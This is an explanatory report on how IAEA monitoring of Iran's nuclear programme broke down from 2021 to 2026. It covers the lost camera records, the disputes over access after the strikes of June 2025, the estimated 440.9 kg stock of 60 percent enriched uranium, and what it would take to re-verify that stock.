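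According to the February report, Iran had taken 97 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, out of monitored storage to replace broken ones. On 11 April 2021, an explosion hit the main enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) estimate in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that the explosion damaged roughly half of the centrifuges operating there. They add that the number of replacements taken from storage would have been concrete evidence of how many were destroyed. The IAEA's cameras were still recording the storage area, but inspectors could no longer see the footage.

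The IAEA's record was already incomplete before February 2021 because Iran was making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that was not under IAEA surveillance.

### The 2021 understanding

In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop inspections that went beyond the safeguards agreement. Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the JCPOA's monitoring measures and the Additional Protocol on 23 February 2021. On 21 February, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation agreed on a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" for up to three months. The two sides did not publish the annex containing the details, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

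The IAEA's devices continued to record, but Iran held the recordings. Iran's envoy to the IAEA later confirmed that Iran would not hand over the memory cards until it returned to the JCPOA, according to Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts. The arrangement let the Iranian government say that it had obeyed the law while still being able to return to the deal. Parliament disagreed and filed a legal complaint calling the understanding a clear violation, Crisis Group reports.

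On 24 May 2021 the two sides extended the understanding by a month. Four days later, according to the IAEA, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the understanding but would keep the data for up to a month. Grossi asked in June what would happen after that and received no answer. For the rest of the summer, the IAEA had only informal indications that its devices were still running.

The IAEA had last exchanged the devices' storage media in late May, so the three-month servicing limit ran out around 24 August. Grossi and Iran's new atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, agreed on 12 September to resume servicing, and inspectors did the work from 20 to 22 September, almost four weeks late. The new media stayed in Iran under IAEA and Iranian seals. Since the IAEA has not been able to review the recordings, it does not know whether any are missing from those weeks.

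### Karaj

The workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. After an attack on the workshop on 23 June 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras. The IAEA asked in July to examine them and got no reply until 30 August. When inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, one had been destroyed and its storage medium was missing. They sealed the storage media from the other three without examining them, so the IAEA could not say whether the footage was still readable.

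Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted that the sabotage had destroyed the missing records. Grossi doubted this and called the disappearance "very strange", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. An attack could plausibly have destroyed a memory card, but this is impossible to check because nobody from the IAEA could see the cameras for ten weeks.

Inspectors also needed to install new cameras in the workshop before production resumed. Iran turned them away from Karaj on 26 September. The IAEA said this was contrary to the agreement made two weeks earlier, but Iran replied that the agreement had never included Karaj. Its envoy said this was because the site was still under criminal investigation, according to EA WorldView, a news and analysis site. Iran refused two more requests in October and said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had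 used the IAEA's cameras to plan the attack. Grossi rejected that idea but offered to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras with IAEA staff present.

Production may have resumed in the meantime. Albright and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2021 that Iran had restarted the workshop and made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges. That is about enough for one cascade, a group of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium. The IAEA could neither confirm nor rule this out.

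The dispute ended on 15 December, when Iran agreed to let the IAEA install replacement cameras by the end of the month. Before the installation, the IAEA gave Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera to analyse. By the time the new cameras were running, the workshop had been unmonitored for about six months. Iran could not fill that gap by releasing the three surviving storage media.

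Iran soon moved the work from Karaj to Natanz, and the production machines were under seal or in front of a camera at every stage. The transfer shows that the two sides could preserve a record when both wanted to. On 22 January 2022, inspectors sealed every production machine at Karaj and then removed the cameras. The IAEA reported on 6 April that inspectors had found the seals still in place at Natanz two days earlier. On 12 April, according to the IAEA, inspectors installed cameras in the new Natanz workshop before removing the seals. Production was due to start the next day.

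The IAEA knew less about a second new workshop, at Isfahan, where it installed cameras on 24 January. The Karaj machines were under seal at the time, so any production at Isfahan would have needed other machines. Inspectors could not tell whether production there had begun because they had no access to the recordings.

### June 2022

On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA that the JCPOA monitoring equipment would be removed. In the same week, the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution criticising Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared locations. Between 9 and 11 June, at Iran's request, inspectors removed the equipment, which consisted of 27 cameras, the on-line enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant and the flow monitor at the Khondab heavy water plant. They stored all of it under IAEA seals at the sites where it had operated.

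About 40 other cameras stayed because the safeguards agreement covers them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The removal therefore hardly affected the record of declared uranium.

The IAEA said on 9 June that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks and the existing data stayed under seal. A longer gap would require much stricter measures. Grossi told reporters that missing this deadline would be a "fatal blow" to the chance of restoring the record.

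The June report gives no calculation for the limit, but it was probably short because the amount a workshop could make unseen grows with time. For example, a workshop that can make 100 rotors a month could make fewer than 100 in four weeks, not enough for one full cascade. In 12 weeks it could make about 280, and its stocks of parts and materials could also change more. This reasoning does not make the fourth week a sharp boundary. The limit seems to reflect a judgement about how much uncertainty the IAEA could accept and still tell the parties to the JCPOA that Iran's declarations were consistent.

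The four weeks ended in early July, and the equipment was still in storage.

### Why complete records would not have been enough

In September 2022, the IAEA said that if Iran returned to the JCPOA, inspectors would need extra access, including under the Additional Protocol, as well as Iran's own records. They would also have to establish whether the sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and accurate. Even if this went well, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in reconciling Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water with the situation before February 2021.

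Even if Iran had given it everything, the IAEA would still have had difficulty connecting the inventory it verified in February 2021 to the one Iran would declare when the agency returned. Good recordings could have accounted for most of what Iran made and removed in the first 15 months, apart from the losses at Karaj. There were no recordings after June 2022, so the IAEA would have had to rely on Iran's own documents for that period, and any error in them would have carried over into the final inventory, however good the earlier footage was.

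Reviewing the footage would also have been an enormous task, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2022) in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*. If each of the 27 cameras had taken a picture every five minutes throughout, they would have produced about 3.7 million pictures. Time and software can solve that problem, but they can't supply missing pictures, such as those from July 2022.

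By November 2022, the IAEA also applied this judgement to ore concentrate, and it expected to need considerable time to establish a new baseline for all the unmonitored items.

### New cameras in 2023 and the verdict of 2025

The IAEA installed cameras at the Isfahan workshops in May 2023, but Iran was still withholding the recordings in September, so the gap in the agency's record remained.

The IAEA's September 2025 report lists when the agency last verified each of Iran's JCPOA commitments. For centrifuge manufacturing, the heavy water plant and ore concentrate, the date is still February 2021. In June 2022 the IAEA had hoped to check Iran's declarations against surveillance footage, but by September 2025 it considered the record of these activities impossible to restore.

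Iran greatly expanded its enrichment plants while this record was missing. In February 2021 it was using about 6,450 centrifuges at Fordow and the main Natanz plant. By June 2025 it had more than 20,000 installed in full-sized cascades at its three declared plants. Inspectors could count these machines, but Albright and colleagues noted in 2022 that it was unclear whether some of the new cascades contained newly built centrifuges or older ones from storage.

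The strikes may have destroyed some of the remaining evidence. In June 2022, inspectors stored cameras and their recordings under seal at the Tehran Research Center and at two workshops in Isfahan. According to the IAEA's analysis of satellite images, the June 2025 attacks hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan, and destroyed two buildings at Karaj. As of September 2025, inspectors had been unable to return to check whether the recordings survived.

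### Voluntary measures and legal duties

Iran has consistently described the measures it ended as voluntary. In a letter of February 2021, it called them "voluntary transparency measures", and in a letter of June 2022, it referred to equipment used "beyond Iran's CSA [comprehensive safeguards agreement] commitments". In October 2021, it told the IAEA that the servicing agreement created no legal obligations and that the agency should not treat it as an entitlement. Iran also had a political grievance because the United States had left the JCPOA in 2018. When Iran began to reduce its own compliance a year later, it cited rights it said it had under two paragraphs of the deal.

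The IAEA did not dispute the word "voluntary" for most of the equipment, and used it in its own account of Iran's decision. It had always distinguished the JCPOA cameras from those required by the safeguards agreement. Its objections were narrower. One was that Iran had excluded Karaj after accepting the September 2021 agreement, although the talks had not exempted any location.

A rule called modified Code 3.1 requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had listed this rule as a voluntary measure. The IAEA replied that the rule is part of the arrangements under the safeguards agreement, that Iran cannot change it alone, and that the agreement has no procedure for suspending it. Iran answered that it had no plans for a new facility in the near future. On 12 June 2025, Iran announced that it intended to establish an enrichment plant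 at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the strikes began first.

Iran has the stronger legal case on the cameras, and the IAEA has the stronger case on Code 3.1. But the gap in inspectors' knowledge is the same whether or not Iran was entitled to end the monitoring.

### How much did the loss matter?

Albright and colleagues were most concerned about the possibility of a secret enrichment plant. They wrote in 2021 that the IAEA could not know whether Iran had moved advanced centrifuges into hidden storage, and judged the agency's ability to detect such a diversion "greatly diminished". The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* focused more on diplomacy, warning that gaps in the data could complicate monitoring if the parties restored the deal. On that view, much of the harm depended on whether the negotiations succeeded.

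The loss arguably mattered less than it seemed, at least before the strikes. By September 2022, Albright and colleagues put Iran's "breakout time", the time a state would need to obtain enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon, at zero, because in their assessment Iran already had enough at 60 percent. They thought it could enrich that stock to weapons grade within weeks, using a few cascades of advanced centrifuges at its declared plants. Hidden centrifuges would have saved little time. Inspectors also still visited those plants and monitored the cascade halls, so the only centrifuges Iran could easily have removed unnoticed were those it had never installed.

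A secret plant would have offered concealment rather than speed, and it could have been small. The two production cascades at the Natanz pilot plant, which Albright and colleagues considered sufficient to enrich the 60 percent stock further, together contained about 330 centrifuges. Before June 2025, Iran could not have supplied a secret plant with uranium from the declared stock without a serious risk that inspectors would find material missing. It could have started from undeclared ore concentrate, which the IAEA was no longer monitoring, but that would have required a secret conversion plant and far more enrichment work.

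Until 13 June 2025, inspectors continued to verify Iran's enriched uranium, which partly made up for the missing centrifuge records. The strikes that began that day badly damaged the declared enrichment plants, so any centrifuges Iran had kept elsewhere became a larger share of its remaining capacity. Inspectors could also no longer check whether the 60 percent enriched uranium was where they had last seen it.

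## What is known about Iran's enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025?

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began. Inspectors have not seen the material since. In February 2026 and again in June, the IAEA reported that it could not provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. Most news reports give the 440.9 kg figure, and journalists sometimes present it as the size of today's stock. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), for example, Iran "maintains" a stockpile of that size.

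### How the IAEA arrived at 440.9 kg

The IAEA's previous estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was 408.6 kg, for 17 May 2025. To update it, the IAEA combined Iran's own information, what inspectors had verified between 17 May and 12 June, and an estimate based on how the plants had run in the past. The new estimate was 32.3 kg higher. Over the same weeks, the stock enriched to 20 percent fell by 90.4 kg, probably because Iran was feeding it back into centrifuges to make 60 percent material.

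The total is a good estimate for 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the quarterly report of 12 November. The remaining 8.0 kg is less than 2 percent of the stock. If the plants made 32.3 kg in 27 days, 8.0 kg is about a week's production, so it may be what they enriched after inspectors last checked the product. It would contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

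The 440.9 kg is the weight of the uranium alone. As UF6, the material weighs about 654 kg, not counting the cylinders. To compare it with the significant quantity, one needs the uranium-235 content:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

These results may be slightly high because the IAEA's category covers uranium enriched "up to" 60 percent. At an average of 59 percent, the stock would contain about 260 kg of uranium-235, or 10.4 significant quantities. This fits what Grossi told the Associated Press in 2025, that the stock could be enough for as many as 10 bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

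Iran also had much larger amounts of less enriched uranium on 13 June 2025.

| Enrichment | Uranium in the form of UF6 | Uranium-235 it could contain at most |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

Another 834.4 kg was in other chemical forms, bringing the IAEA's estimate of the total enriched stock to 9,874.9 kg. The uranium enriched to 5 percent may contain more uranium-235 than the 60 percent material, but would need far more enrichment to reach weapons grade.

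### What the evidence can support

The evidence about the 60 percent stock ranges from direct measurement to almost nothing.

| Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Measured before the strikes | 432.9 kg of the 60 percent uranium |
| Estimated for 13 June 2025 | The remaining 8.0 kg |
| Inferred from satellite images | Damage to buildings; vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels; activity at Natanz and Fordow |
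| Unknown | How much uranium survives, where it is, and whether Iran has converted it or enriched it further |

Iran may have moved the stock soon after the measurements and the estimate were made. On 13 June 2025, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility. Iran could have moved cylinders in the nine days before the United States joined the attacks on 22 June, while no inspectors were at work. It would have had to do so during an Israeli bombing campaign, and Araghchi's letter does not show that it moved anything.

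Satellite images are better evidence about the plants than about the uranium. The IAEA concluded from them that the attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz pilot plant and extensively damaged its underground part. It also saw signs of direct hits on the underground halls of the main Natanz plant, and it expected very significant damage at Fordow. But an image of a collapsed roof cannot show whether a steel cylinder of uranium underneath has leaked or was removed before the attack.

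Iranian officials have said that this damage stopped the country's uranium enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The satellite evidence makes that believable for Natanz and Fordow, but it cannot rule out enrichment at a site inspectors have never seen, especially since the IAEA had already lost its record of Iran's centrifuges.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours strong pressure on Iran, puts more than 9,000 kg of enriched uranium at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. In FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), the analyst Andrea Stricker calls this material inaccessible and writes that Iran is not believed to have recovered it, though whether it survived is unknown. Stricker does not say who believes this or on what evidence. The belief may rest on unpublished government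 intelligence, which outsiders cannot check as they could an inspector's measurement.

### Two unknowns at Isfahan

Iran kept some of its most highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA's report of 27 February 2026, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes the tunnels as a store for UF6 enriched to 20 and 60 percent, which belonged to four nearby plants that convert uranium or make fuel. The IAEA did not state how much was there.

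On 6 February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle activity around the entrance to the complex. It asked to inspect the tunnels and verify the inventory as soon as possible. Iran answered the same day that nobody could expect normal safeguards at a complex that had come under illegal military attack, and inspectors did not gain access.

The vehicles could have been removing uranium, but they could equally have been bringing materials to repair or block the entrance. Counting them would not show which, because a few lorries could carry the whole 60 percent stock (about 654 kg of UF6) in its cylinders, and a repair crew might need many more. The images were a good reason to ask for an inspection, but they were weak evidence about what had happened to the stock. The IAEA likewise wrote that, without access, it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the activity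 it saw at Natanz and Fordow.

Inspectors also do not know the exact location of Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, which is at Isfahan. In a letter of 12 June 2025, Iran said the plant was at the site of a company that makes reactor fuel, and offered to show inspectors the design documents at the plant. The strikes prevented the visit planned for the next day, and the IAEA has seen neither the plant nor the documents. Iran wrote that it "intends to establish" the plant, so it may have been an empty hall at the time or may already have contained centrifuges.

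In February 2026, Iran added that this plant had also been attacked. To check this claim, the IAEA offered on 18 February to begin by examining the design documents elsewhere, such as at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Inspectors would not have had to enter a bombed site, but Iran had still not shown them the documents by November.

Reuters reported on 13 November 2026 that diplomats believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets in June 2025, although one senior diplomat said the plant's location was still unknown. If they are right and Iran stored the uranium in these same tunnels, a possible enrichment site and a stock of highly enriched feed material are close together. That would make the tunnels the most important place for inspectors to visit, whatever the vehicles were doing there.

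### Which sites inspectors have visited

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA, plus one smaller location in Tehran. The IAEA lists 13 of the facilities as undamaged by the strikes of June 2025 and eight as damaged. Seven of the damaged facilities contained nuclear material. The remaining facility, which is in neither group, is the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never visited. Since the strikes, inspectors have visited most of the undamaged facilities and none of the others.

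The IAEA stopped its inspections on 13 June 2025 for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides that the conditions for resuming it exist. Inspectors returned in late August, but only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

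On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Araghchi signed an arrangement in Cairo for restarting inspections, covering all declared facilities and nuclear material. The IAEA would give advance notice of visits to undamaged facilities, Iran would report on the damaged ones "at the earliest possible time", and experts from both sides would review how to inspect each facility. Grossi announced that Iran and the agency would "now resume cooperation in a respectful and comprehensive way", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. But the arrangement set no deadline for Iran's report, and inspections of the damaged plants depended on further talks.

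France, Germany and the United Kingdom had started a process to restore the UN sanctions that the JCPOA had lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement in response, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. It still let inspectors into four facilities in Tehran during the following weeks, and on 12 November the IAEA noted that it had received no official notice that the arrangement was over. On 20 November, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium stock, Iran officially notified the agency that the arrangement was "no longer valid".

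Iran still allowed some access after that. Inspectors visited the small location in Tehran on 14 February 2026 and a waste store at Karaj the next day. By then, they had been to every undamaged facility except Karun, a power plant in early construction that contains no nuclear material.

On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. Inspections have since resumed only at Bushehr. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad in June, but inspectors had not returned to the other sites when the fighting restarted.

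| IAEA report | Main inspections in the period |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | Bushehr |
| 12 November 2025 | Bushehr and four facilities in Tehran |
| 27 February 2026 | Four facilities at Isfahan, the Karaj waste store and the small location in Tehran |
| 4 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| 1 September 2026 | None |
| 13 November 2026 | Bushehr |

As of late December 2025, inspectors on these visits had found no sign that Iran was separating plutonium at the Tehran Research Reactor or a nearby medical isotope laboratory. By 4 June 2026, they could no longer confirm this. None of the visits gave them access to the uranium enriched to 60 percent that Iran had declared at the damaged sites. They have most often visited Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 percent.

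The IAEA revised its account of what knowledge it had lost as its access changed. In September 2025, it reported losing continuity of knowledge of the current inventories of nuclear material in Iran. In November, after the visits in Tehran, it reported this loss only for the material at the damaged facilities. In February 2026, it listed the size of the uranium stockpile "at the affected facilities" among the things it could not verify. The equivalent list in its 4 June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), omitted that restriction. The agency also wrote that it could not meet its obligations at any declared facility except Bushehr.

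### Why published accounts of the inspections disagree

Several published accounts suggest that inspectors saw much less than this. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that Bushehr was the only facility the IAEA had inspected "since last June". Elsewhere in the article, "last June" means June 2025. If it means the same here, the claim is wrong, though it is correct for the period since the attacks of 28 February 2026.

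FDD says instead that Iran allowed access to several undamaged sites until late 2025 but permitted verification at only one. This account may be based on the first weeks after the Cairo arrangement. The IAEA had given notice of inspections at facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, and at first Iran allowed only the one at the Tehran Research Reactor. But the IAEA then recorded seven inspections at four facilities in Tehran, and its February report lists two further visits in 2026. The IAEA's reports are better evidence because they name the facilities and identify which requests Iran refused.

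Different ways of counting also cause confusion. The IAEA counts Bushehr's three reactor units as three facilities, although two are not yet running. By its count, inspectors had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities by November 2025, but those seven are at only two locations, Bushehr and the Tehran site.

Grossi told the IAEA Board on 7 September 2026 that the agency had lost its record of the enriched uranium at Iran's damaged facilities more than a year earlier. He also said that inspectors had been unable to visit any declared facility during the latest reporting period, which began after their visit to Bushehr in early June. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*, which quotes his statement at length, makes the broader claim that the IAEA has been "completely blind" to Iran's nuclear programme since at least June 2025.

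### The missing special report

To re-verify the uranium at the bombed sites, inspectors would need a list of what is there now, but they have only Iran's declarations from before the strikes. The IAEA says Article 68 of the safeguards agreement requires Iran to send "without delay" a special report on the damaged facilities and their nuclear material.

Iran at first treated this report as negotiable. On 14 August 2025, it sent the IAEA a draft of a new arrangement, under which it would report on the damaged facilities within a month of the two sides finalising the text. They would then negotiate how to cooperate at those sites. For undamaged facilities, the IAEA would have to request inspections case by case. The IAEA's report of 3 September, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), also records Grossi's reply on 15 August that Iran could not suspend the existing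 agreement and should prepare special reports on its highly enriched and low enriched uranium.

In Cairo, Iran accepted the duty to report, but it never sent a report. The IAEA reminded it in October and November 2025 and again in January 2026. In the January letter, the agency warned that without the reports and access to check them, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. As of 19 November 2026, Iran had still not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to the Reuters article *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

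A report would commit Iran to an account that inspectors could test, though it would not prove anything by itself. If Iran declared 300 kg in the tunnels and inspectors found 250 kg, they would have a 50 kg discrepancy to investigate. Without a declaration, they would have no Iranian figure to compare with what they found. Iranian officials may not know the condition of cylinders under collapsed tunnels, but they could say so in the report and state where the cylinders were when the bombs fell.

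### Iran's reasons for refusing access

Iran does not claim to have left its safeguards agreement. In November 2026, it told the IAEA that it had a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards as soon as legal and practical conditions allowed. Its officials give three main reasons why those conditions have not yet been met.

One issue is the threat of further attacks. In its November letter, Iran objected to what it called persistent and explicit public threats by the US president against its nuclear facilities. The attacks of February 2026, less than two weeks after inspectors had visited Karaj, show that the threat is real. The IAEA told Iran on 3 February that Iran cannot make cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog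 chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Iran also worries about confidentiality. An exact list of where its uranium is would help anyone planning another strike. In its November letter, Iran complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurance that nobody would disclose or misuse what it told the IAEA. Mistrust had already grown in May 2025, when two inspectors took pages describing the interior of Fordow back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the plant. The IAEA returned the pages, said it regretted the oversight and denied any breach of confidentiality, but Iran barred the two inspectors.

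The third reason is physical danger. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told its Board on 9 September that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible" (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He pointed out that the agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He argued that international law lets a state suspend a treaty duty when unforeseen events make the duty impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He also said that the loss of continuity of knowledge was a direct consequence of an unlawful war and that Iran was not to blame.

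France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States disputed this at the same meeting. In their joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but cited the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspectors from entering the damaged facilities and that inspectors could return at short notice. The European Union took the same position in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) and asked Iran for updated declarations on the quantity and location of its nuclear material.

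Iran's safety argument is strongest for periods of fighting, when the IAEA also kept its inspectors away. It is weaker for the quieter months between the two wars, when Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites but not damaged ones. It hardly applies to a written report or to design documents in a Tehran office. Iran's more serious objection to providing those is confidentiality. Iran has reason to fear that information about its uranium could help an attacker, but the agreement would achieve little if a state could withhold the location of its most sensitive material whenever it felt threatened.

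Najafi also told the Board that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" in Iran. That may well be true, but inspectors cannot detect or rule out the diversion of material they cannot see.

### From the September referral to the November Board meeting

On 9 September 2026, the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's foreign ministry replied that any supposed non-compliance resulted from the US and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks could explain why Iran has refused access since then, but the Board had already found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before they began. That finding concerned Iran's failure to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities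 at several other locations.

The vote has not led to any inspections of the damaged sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Security Council action as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 24 September that the country was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

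In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. By then, inspectors had missed about 17 consecutive monthly checks of the highly enriched uranium. When the Board met on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium had been lost for a year and a half. Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), an article from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV.

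## What would it take to rebuild the account in Iran, and what would stay uncertain?

If Iran let inspectors back in, they could re-verify its enriched uranium much as they would the cylinders from a flooded storeroom, with a list, a scale and samples. But they have no up-to-date list, and much of the uranium probably lies under rubble. The work would have to go in roughly this order:

1. Iran declares what it has, where it is, and what it thinks the strikes destroyed.
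2. Engineers make the sites safe enough to enter.
3. Crews bring out the containers.
4. Inspectors match each container with their records from before the strikes.
5. They weigh the contents and take samples.
6. They estimate how much uranium remains in the wrecked plants.
7. They put what they have found under seals and cameras, as a new baseline.

### From a declaration to a list of cylinders

After the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA asked Iran for a report on its uranium and updated design information on the bombed plants. Inspectors need the design information to know which rooms, tanks and pipes could contain material. In *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran*, Ruhe (2026) proposes that Iran declare much more, including its unenriched uranium, undamaged centrifuges and centrifuge workshops. Ruhe wrote the report for JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close military ties between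 the United States and Israel. Iran should submit its declaration, whatever its scope, before anyone starts digging, because otherwise Iran could adjust the declaration to match what the crews find.

Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, warns of unexploded bombs and of toxic and radioactive uranium compounds in the debris at the sites. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, suggests that the agency's safeguards, security and safety staff help Iran's atomic energy organisation recover and sort the material. Joint work would also produce better evidence. If Iranian crews recovered the cylinders alone, inspectors could later measure the contents but would have no independent record of where each cylinder had been. They would need that record to judge whether bombs could have destroyed the missing ones.

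Inspectors could start a new record before the digging ends by putting cameras and seals at the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels. These would record whatever came out from that day on, so the gap in the record would stop growing, at least for those tunnels.

The number of containers is probably small. According to Rauf, highly enriched UF6 usually goes into cylinders about a metre long and 12 cm across, because too much of it in one vessel could start a chain reaction. He thinks 16 or more of these cylinders could hold the whole 60 percent stock. Ruhe writes that Iran moved much of the stock to Isfahan in 18 containers before the US attack, and that Grossi estimates about two-thirds of it is there. If the 18 containers held that entire two-thirds, each held about 16 kg of uranium, and the full stock would fill about 27. Crews would have to keep recovered cylinders apart and dry, because a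 chain reaction starts more easily when cylinders are close together or water is present.

According to Rauf, the IAEA's records from late May and early June 2025 include a count of tagged cylinders by quantity and enrichment. Inspectors can check the number on each recovered cylinder against those records before they measure the contents. Measuring every cylinder instead of a sample makes sense because there are so few and each holds so much uranium.

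### What damage does to the measurements

UF6 is solid at room temperature, so an intact cylinder that spent a year under rubble should still contain what Iran put in it. If the cylinder has cracked, moisture from the air gets in and reacts with the UF6 to form solid uranyl fluoride and hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and poisonous gas that escapes. The reaction changes the weight of the contents but not the amount of uranium or its enrichment.

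For example, 24 kg of UF6 contains about 16 kg of uranium. If all of it reacted and the dry residue stayed in the cylinder, the contents would weigh about 21 kg. An inspector who assumed the residue was UF6 would calculate 14 kg of uranium and wrongly report 2 kg missing. Chemical analysis would correct the mistake, but it needs a representative sample. Operators usually get one by heating a cylinder until the contents melt and mix, which is dangerous if the cylinder is damaged.

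A burst cylinder would be even harder to account for. Uranyl fluoride dissolves easily, so rain or groundwater could spread it through the debris. Inspectors would then be measuring contaminated concrete, which is more like a waste store than a storeroom. The IAEA's reference value for uncertainty for a waste store is 25 percent.

A rebuilt account would also have to include uranium at the enrichment plants that was never in a product cylinder. In 2022, Iran estimated that it had "dumped" 10.1 kg of UF6 at Fordow without using it for enrichment. The IAEA noted that the gas was still in the plant's equipment, that nobody had measured it, and that its enrichment might be slightly above 5 percent. After a bombing, similar leftovers could be in broken pipes, crushed centrifuges, or the vessels where the plant freezes gas before withdrawing it.

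Iran may also have deliberately converted some of the uranium to metal or oxide, which changes the chemical compound but not the isotopes, or diluted it, which lowers the enrichment and increases the total weight. Inspectors would have to balance the uranium-235 across all of Iran's stocks, because uranium missing from the 60 percent category might now be in another.

### If 400 kg turns up

Suppose that after months of work, inspectors have verified 400 kg of uranium at 60 percent, out of the estimated 440.9 kg.

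440.9 kg − 400 kg = 40.9 kg of uranium

40.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 24.5 kg of uranium-235

The shortfall is about 9 percent of the stock and just under one significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235). It is still a concern because, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), 40 kg of this material is enough for a weapon without further enrichment.

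| Possible explanation | How much it could cover | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate was too high | About 10 kg | Plant logs up to 13 June; partly filled cylinders |
| The strikes dispersed the uranium | All of it | Pieces of numbered cylinders, with enough residue at 60 percent |
| Iran diluted or converted it | All of it | A matching increase in another stock |
| Iran hid it | All of it | No residue where the cylinders stood; signs of transport; uranium found elsewhere |

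Estimation error cannot explain most of the gap. Inspectors had verified all but 8.0 kg of the stock. Even if the plants had made none of that 8.0 kg, 32.9 kg would still be missing. Measurement error might account for about 2 kg more, based on the IAEA's reference value of 0.2 percent for enrichment plants. That leaves about 31 kg, containing about 19 kg of uranium-235.

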